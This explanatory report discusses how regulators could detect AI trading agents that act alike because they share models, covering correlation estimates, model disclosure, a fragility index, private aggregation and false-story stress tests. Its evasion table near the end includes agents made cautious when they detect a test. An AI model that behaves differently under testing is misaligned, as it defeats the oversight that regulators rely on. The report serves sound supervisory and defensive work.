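| Indian algorithm identifiers | Which approved algorithm sent an order | The model inside it, and slower home-made programs |
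| Polymarket's blockchain records | Completed trades and the wallets behind them | Owners' names, unfilled orders and the model |

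## What would regulators need to detect AI traders acting alike?

None of the existing records identifies the model behind a trade, but adding that information would solve only part of the problem. Accounts also trade alike when they respond to the same true news. If the government reports unexpectedly high inflation, thousands of people and programs will rightly sell bonds within minutes. A high correlation between accounts therefore does not by itself prove there is a problem. Regulators also have to find out how much of the correlation comes from shared models and whether those models are wrong.

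The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Few of them collected any data on whether AI makes firms trade alike, and nobody yet had a direct measure of it, so the FSB could suggest only indirect signs to watch, such as how many firms use each popular model.

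### Estimating correlation from two sums

Checking every pair among 1,000 accounts takes 499,500 comparisons. Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* describes a shortcut that gives the average across all pairs from two sums.

Count each account's net purchases of a contract in each hour, with sales as negative numbers. Let V be the variance of the accounts' total order flow, meaning all their net purchases added together. Let A be the total of the accounts' own variances. If the accounts trade independently, V equals A. If they tend to buy and sell together, V is larger. For N accounts with equal variances, the average correlation is

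r = (V/A − 1) / (N − 1)

Suppose each of 1,000 accounts has a variance of 1, so A is 1,000, and the regulator finds that V is 50,950. The average correlation is then 49.95/999, or 0.05. Two accounts with that correlation would look almost unrelated, yet the effective number of traders is only 1,000 × A/V, or about 20. The standard deviation of total order flow is about seven times what it would be if the accounts were independent.

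Real accounts differ in size, so Kohli divides each account's trades by that account's typical trade size before adding them up. Every account then counts equally, which suits a regulator who wants to know how many separate opinions are in the market. But large accounts move prices more, so the regulator should also calculate V/A from the unadjusted trades.

The estimate becomes more reliable with more periods of data. Its standard error is about √(2/T) of its value, where T is the number of independent periods. With 250 periods, the standard error is about 9%, so an estimate of 20 traders would usually be within two of the truth. A few hectic days can dominate real trading data, which would make the estimate less reliable.

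The method fails if it includes every account, because each purchase is someone else's sale and net purchases always add up to zero. The regulator has to choose a group, such as customers of retail brokers, and leave out the market makers on the other side of their trades.

An average can also hide a cluster. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 accounts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and the rest trade independently. The average correlation is below 0.01 and the effective number is about 112, which looks safe, but the 100 correlated accounts act like about 1.2 independent traders. To find them, the regulator would have to repeat the calculation for each group of accounts that share an app, a broker or a model.

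### Telling a shared model from shared news

If a regulator knows which provider's model each account uses, it can check whether accounts that share a provider trade more alike than accounts that don't. Suppose the average correlation between two accounts' trades is 0.12 when they share a provider and 0.05 when they don't. News reaches both groups, so the extra 0.07 probably comes from the shared provider.

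This works only if the accounts are otherwise similar. A provider that is popular with sports bettors might appear to make its users trade alike when the real cause is that they follow the same teams. A broker could solve this by randomly assigning new customers' agents to different models, if the customers agree.

The comparison can't detect mistakes that every provider's models make. The remaining 0.05 could come from true news, a shared error or both. Ross and colleagues make the same point by splitting the part of an agent's trading that the price gap doesn't explain into influences shared by one model family, influences shared by all agents, and the agent's own behavior. Comparing providers reveals only the first, so finding no difference between them should not reassure a regulator much.

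Some shared influences are unrelated to forecasts. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the main one was that all agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Customers who open $500 accounts through the same promotion could trade alike for a similar reason.

A third group, made up of people who trade by hand, would help. If their orders had an average correlation of 0.03, habits common to all AI models might account for up to 0.02 of the 0.05. But some of these people ask a chatbot before they trade, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

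Model updates provide a cleaner test, because a provider usually releases an update for reasons unrelated to any particular contract. Suppose accounts on the updated model go from buying 100 contracts an hour to 2,100, while accounts on other models go from 100 to 300. News may explain the increase of 200 that both groups share, and the update probably caused the other 1,800. The evidence is weaker if customers switch to the new version on different days. It is also weaker for shares in AI companies, because the release is news about them.

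Regulators could also use model outages to check whether accounts trade less alike while the model is down. Earlier studies used outages to measure how much people trade with AI. If the accounts' trades stay just as correlated during an outage, the model is probably not the cause. A three-hour outage gives only three hourly observations, so regulators would have to combine many outages.

### A standing test of the main models

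A regulator could also question the models directly, without trading records. Each morning it could draw 200 open event contracts at random, ask each of the six most popular models about every contract five times, and store the answers. Only some runs should include the market price, because some real agents see it and others don't. If each run costs 50 cents, including a news search, the test would cost $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. That is 0.3% of the CFTC's fiscal 2025 budget.

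The regulator would first look for contracts on which the models agree with one another but not with the price, since their forecasts would push agents built on them to trade in the same direction. Suppose the market gives each of 100 unrelated events about a 40% chance, and all the models give each about 58%. If about 40 of the events happen, the models share a mistake. If about 58 happen, trading on their forecasts would have made the prices more accurate. Luck typically changes the count by about five, so 100 events are enough to distinguish these cases, but ten are not.

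The test shows how agents might trade, but a real agent also has its developer's instructions, its own data and a limit on its stakes. Brokers could make the test more realistic by giving the regulator the standard instructions they use for customers' agents. The regulator could then check whether accounts had bought the contracts that were underpriced according to the models' forecasts. A match would be much stronger evidence than either the forecasts or the orders alone.

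The regulator should not publish the answers until the contracts settle. Traders could otherwise buy ahead of the agents, and other AI forecasters might copy the numbers.

The closest official work is Project Logos, the BIS's simulated market. Its aims include comparing language-model agents with simpler rule-based programs, seeing whether the agents amplify stress, and testing ways to change their behavior. Such experiments are better suited to finding causes because researchers control everything the agents see, but the experiments can't show whether today's models disagree with today's prices.

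### Asking which model is behind an agent

Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms consider requiring disclosure of the model behind an agent, and Ross and colleagues raise such a requirement as a possible regulation. A useful record would include the original model, its version, the date of any change, and whether the model or a fixed rule chose the order. It should also note whether a person approved the trade, since the Financial Stability Board warns that more autonomous systems could make correlated trading worse.

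The app or broker that runs an agent usually knows which model it uses and what it trades. The model provider knows which customers sent it questions but usually not what they traded. A broker with one standard agent could report this information by adding a few fields to files it already sends. Reporting would cost more for a fund whose software switches between models from one task to the next.

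The form should ask what each model was built from. Authorities told the FSB that when firms modify a model they bought, some describe it as a third party's and others as their own. Two funds could adapt the same open model and both report an in-house system.

Even accurate model names would not tell regulators how similar two models are. The standing test could detect a pair like the Google and Writer models that shared nearly all their wrong answers. If regulators only counted providers, they would treat those two models as independent.

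### The effective number as a warning sign

Begin and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor the effective number as a measure of a market's integrity. An exchange already has the order data for this calculation, which takes almost no computing power. Only a regulator could combine orders from several exchanges.

A low number is not always bad, since agents that all act on a correct forecast will also produce one. Begin and colleagues use the measure as an approximation and acknowledge that they did not derive it from how prices form.

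The effective number would also make a poor target. Suppose a platform promised to keep it above 30, and the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example count as 20. If each account added random trades as large as its existing ones, the average correlation would fall from 0.05 to 0.025 and the effective number would rise to about 38. But the shared orders would remain, and the variance of total order flow would rise slightly, from 50,950 to 51,950. The platform would meet its target without making the price any more stable.

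### Kohli's fragility index

Kohli's fragility index avoids this problem by measuring how much agents trade together and how easily their trading moves prices. It estimates the size of a market-wide fall that they might cause:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − k)

Here s is the standard deviation of agents' total daily order flow, as a fraction of the market's daily volume. The market's daily volatility is σ, and Y is a constant that describes price impact. The feedback term, k, is the size of the price fall that agents cause by responding to an earlier fall, relative to that earlier fall.

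Suppose σ is 1%, s is 4% and Y is 1. Without feedback, the index is 20 basis points, or 0.2%. Suppose agents also respond to a 1% fall by selling 2% of daily volume, and those sales lower the price by another 0.2%. Then k is 0.2 and the index rises to 25 basis points.

To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies for five years each, randomly varying features such as the agents' share of the market, the number of model providers and the selling rules. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and the tail loss from the second half. Tail loss is the fall that agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Kohli fitted the relationship between the index and tail loss on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80.

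| Measure from the first half | Variation in later tail loss it explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Variability of agents' order flow | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of agents' orders | 1% |
| Concentration of model providers | None |

The average correlation of orders, which the two sums measure, barely predicted a market-wide fall because it doesn't account for how much the agents trade. Removing the feedback term made no difference, and the index still explained 56%, so a regulator could start with the simpler version.

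This was an easier test than a real market would be, because prices in all 240 economies followed the same general price-impact formula that the index uses. The forecasts were off by 39 basis points on average, compared with a median tail loss of 87. Kohli says the index would need recalibrating once real data on agents' orders became available.

Brokers and trading apps hold the order data, prices are public, and brokers routinely estimate price impact from their own trades. The main expense would come from agreeing which orders come from agents and reporting them every day. A regulator could not use this version to find a mispriced event contract or crowding in one company's shares, because that would require separate totals for each asset.

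### Collecting totals without customers' trades

A regulator can calculate all these measures of order flow from totals, so it does not need to see each customer's trades. Brokers can also hide their own totals from the regulator. Suppose three brokers' customers bought 120, −40 and 70 contracts. The brokers agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, say 500, −200 and −300, and each broker adds one of them to its total. They report 620, −240 and −230, which still add up to the true total of 150. Real systems do this safely with a cryptographic method called secure aggregation.

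The system then adds a random amount to the total, so nobody can tell from the result whether a particular customer traded. Each broker also caps every customer's contribution, which makes individuals harder to identify but undercounts trading by the largest customers.

Kohli tested a brake on agents' trading that responded to these noisy totals. With exact totals, the brake reduced the tail loss by 41%. It did the same with noisy totals from ten million customers, even under the strictest privacy setting. With 100,000 customers at that setting, it reduced the loss by only 24%, and the noise triggered the brake on an additional 23% of days.

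Small markets are even harder to monitor. By Kohli's formula, protecting the 1,000 accounts in the earlier example at the strictest setting, with daily totals for five years, would require noise with a typical size of about 270, which is larger than the typical order flow of 226. The regulator could still estimate the average correlation over the five years to within about 10%, but it could not tell what had happened on a particular day. Most event contracts probably have too few AI traders for a daily alarm that also protects privacy.

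### Testing agents with a false story

A stress test can show how agents would behave in conditions that haven't occurred yet. The regulator would give agents a copy of the market, insert a false story into their news, and record the orders they try to place. The copy must be closed, because a leaked story could cause the panic it describes.

Suppose 1,000 agents each hold $20,000 of the same bond fund, and each $1 million of sales lowers the fund's price by 0.1%. If 70% of the agents sell everything after reading the story, their $14 million of sales would lower the price by about 1.4%. The regulator could repeat the test with the story on one website instead of five. If the share that sells drops to 20%, the agents are probably counting copies of one report as separate evidence.

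The test also needs true stories, because an agent that ignores all bad news would pass a test of only false reports but trade poorly and make prices less accurate. The regulator could show the story first to one provider's agents and then to every provider's to find out whether a fault is limited to one model or common to all of them.

Brokers and funds would have to supply working copies of their agents, including instructions and risk limits, which makes this the most expensive tool for firms. The regulator could start with the few apps that have the most customers.

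The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that such tests are valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI trading. The letter describes broader scenario analysis, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of when AI agents might herd. If the simulations show which design features cause herding, regulators could check agents for those features before running a full test.

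### Evasion and false alarms

Most small investors would have no reason to hide which model they use, but a fund or a trading app might, especially if an alarm could lead to limits on its trading.

| Tool | How firms or traders could evade it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Standing test | Give agents private instructions that change the model's answers | Models agree because they noticed something the market missed |
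| Model disclosure | Report an adapted model as their own, or have a person type in the agent's orders | Many accounts use one model but trade on different information |
| Effective number | Spread trades across exchanges or add random ones | Accounts react correctly to major news |
| Fragility index | Use brokers outside the reporting system | Agents trade heavily, but other investors easily absorb their orders |
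| Private totals | Submit false figures, which are hard to check once masked | Random noise looks like a burst of trading |
| False-story test | Make agents cautious when they detect a test | Agents fail because the test blocks sources they would normally check |

False alarms will be common if serious cases are rare. Suppose an exchange lists 10,000 contracts and AI agents have badly mispriced 20 of them. A measure that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other contracts would flag 16 mispriced contracts and about 100 others. A small agency could waste most of its time on the false alarms.

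Using the standing test as a second check would help. If it confirmed 80% of the real cases and only 5% of the false ones, about 13 real and 5 false cases would remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true when surprising news affects both.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small traders

Regulators have a strong reason not to collect customers' conversations with AI agents, because customers may discuss their debts, their health or their plans to leave a job, and a regulator's file could leak. A regulator can do most of the routine work with model names and totals, and use its existing powers to request individual records only after an alarm. This would still reveal something about customers in very small groups, and secure aggregation offers little protection if brokers and the operator collude.

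Funds may object that their choice of model is a trade secret. A rival who learned which model a fund used could run the same model and guess the fund's next trades. Confidential reports to the regulator would reduce this risk but not remove it. They would also reveal far less than the source code that the CFTC once wanted to be able to inspect under Regulation AT, because grouping similar agents requires only the original model and the date of each change, not the fund's instructions or data.

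A rule that exempted every small account would miss the case that matters most here, in which thousands of small accounts trade alike. But someone with a $200 account should not have to file a technical report every time a model changes. The app they trade through could file one report for all of its customers, and people who build their own agents could name the model when they request direct access to the exchange. Short forms may also produce better data. One authority told the FSB that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple.

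Some regulators also prefer not to write rules for one technology. The two-sums estimate suits them because it works for any group of accounts. With suitable records, it could have revealed the one-sided selling by portfolio insurers in 1987. Regulators need information about AI only when they later look for a cause.

### What could follow an alarm

The mildest response is to tell the firms involved. In *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Commons reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the Bank usually does this first, then speaks to regulators. A private warning may be enough if agents have misread a contract's rules or relied on a faulty data feed. The model provider could correct the error, or brokers could add a check before their agents trade.

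If an event contract seems mispriced, the exchange could clarify the contract's wording or pay market makers to offer more trades, which would make it cheaper for informed traders to correct the price. The regulator should be wary of announcing that the price is wrong, because the AI agents may know something it does not. It could instead publish facts, such as the share of recent purchases that came from accounts using one model. Even publishing these facts could encourage other traders to trade ahead of the agents, as some did with portfolio insurers in 1987.

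If the danger is simultaneous selling, the regulator could ask brokers to vary the settings of their selling rules and spread large sales over several days. These measures worked in Kohli's simulation. According to Seers (2026), the Bank of England is considering a market-wide kill switch. In an emergency, it would also stop the people and programs trying to correct the price, so limiting the agents' orders would usually be a better first step.

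Regulators may not have the power to require all of this. Britain can put technology companies under direct oversight if their failure would threaten the financial system, although it had not chosen any by April 2026. Those powers are for services that fail or are disrupted, so they might not cover a model that runs without interruption but gives many customers the same wrong forecast.
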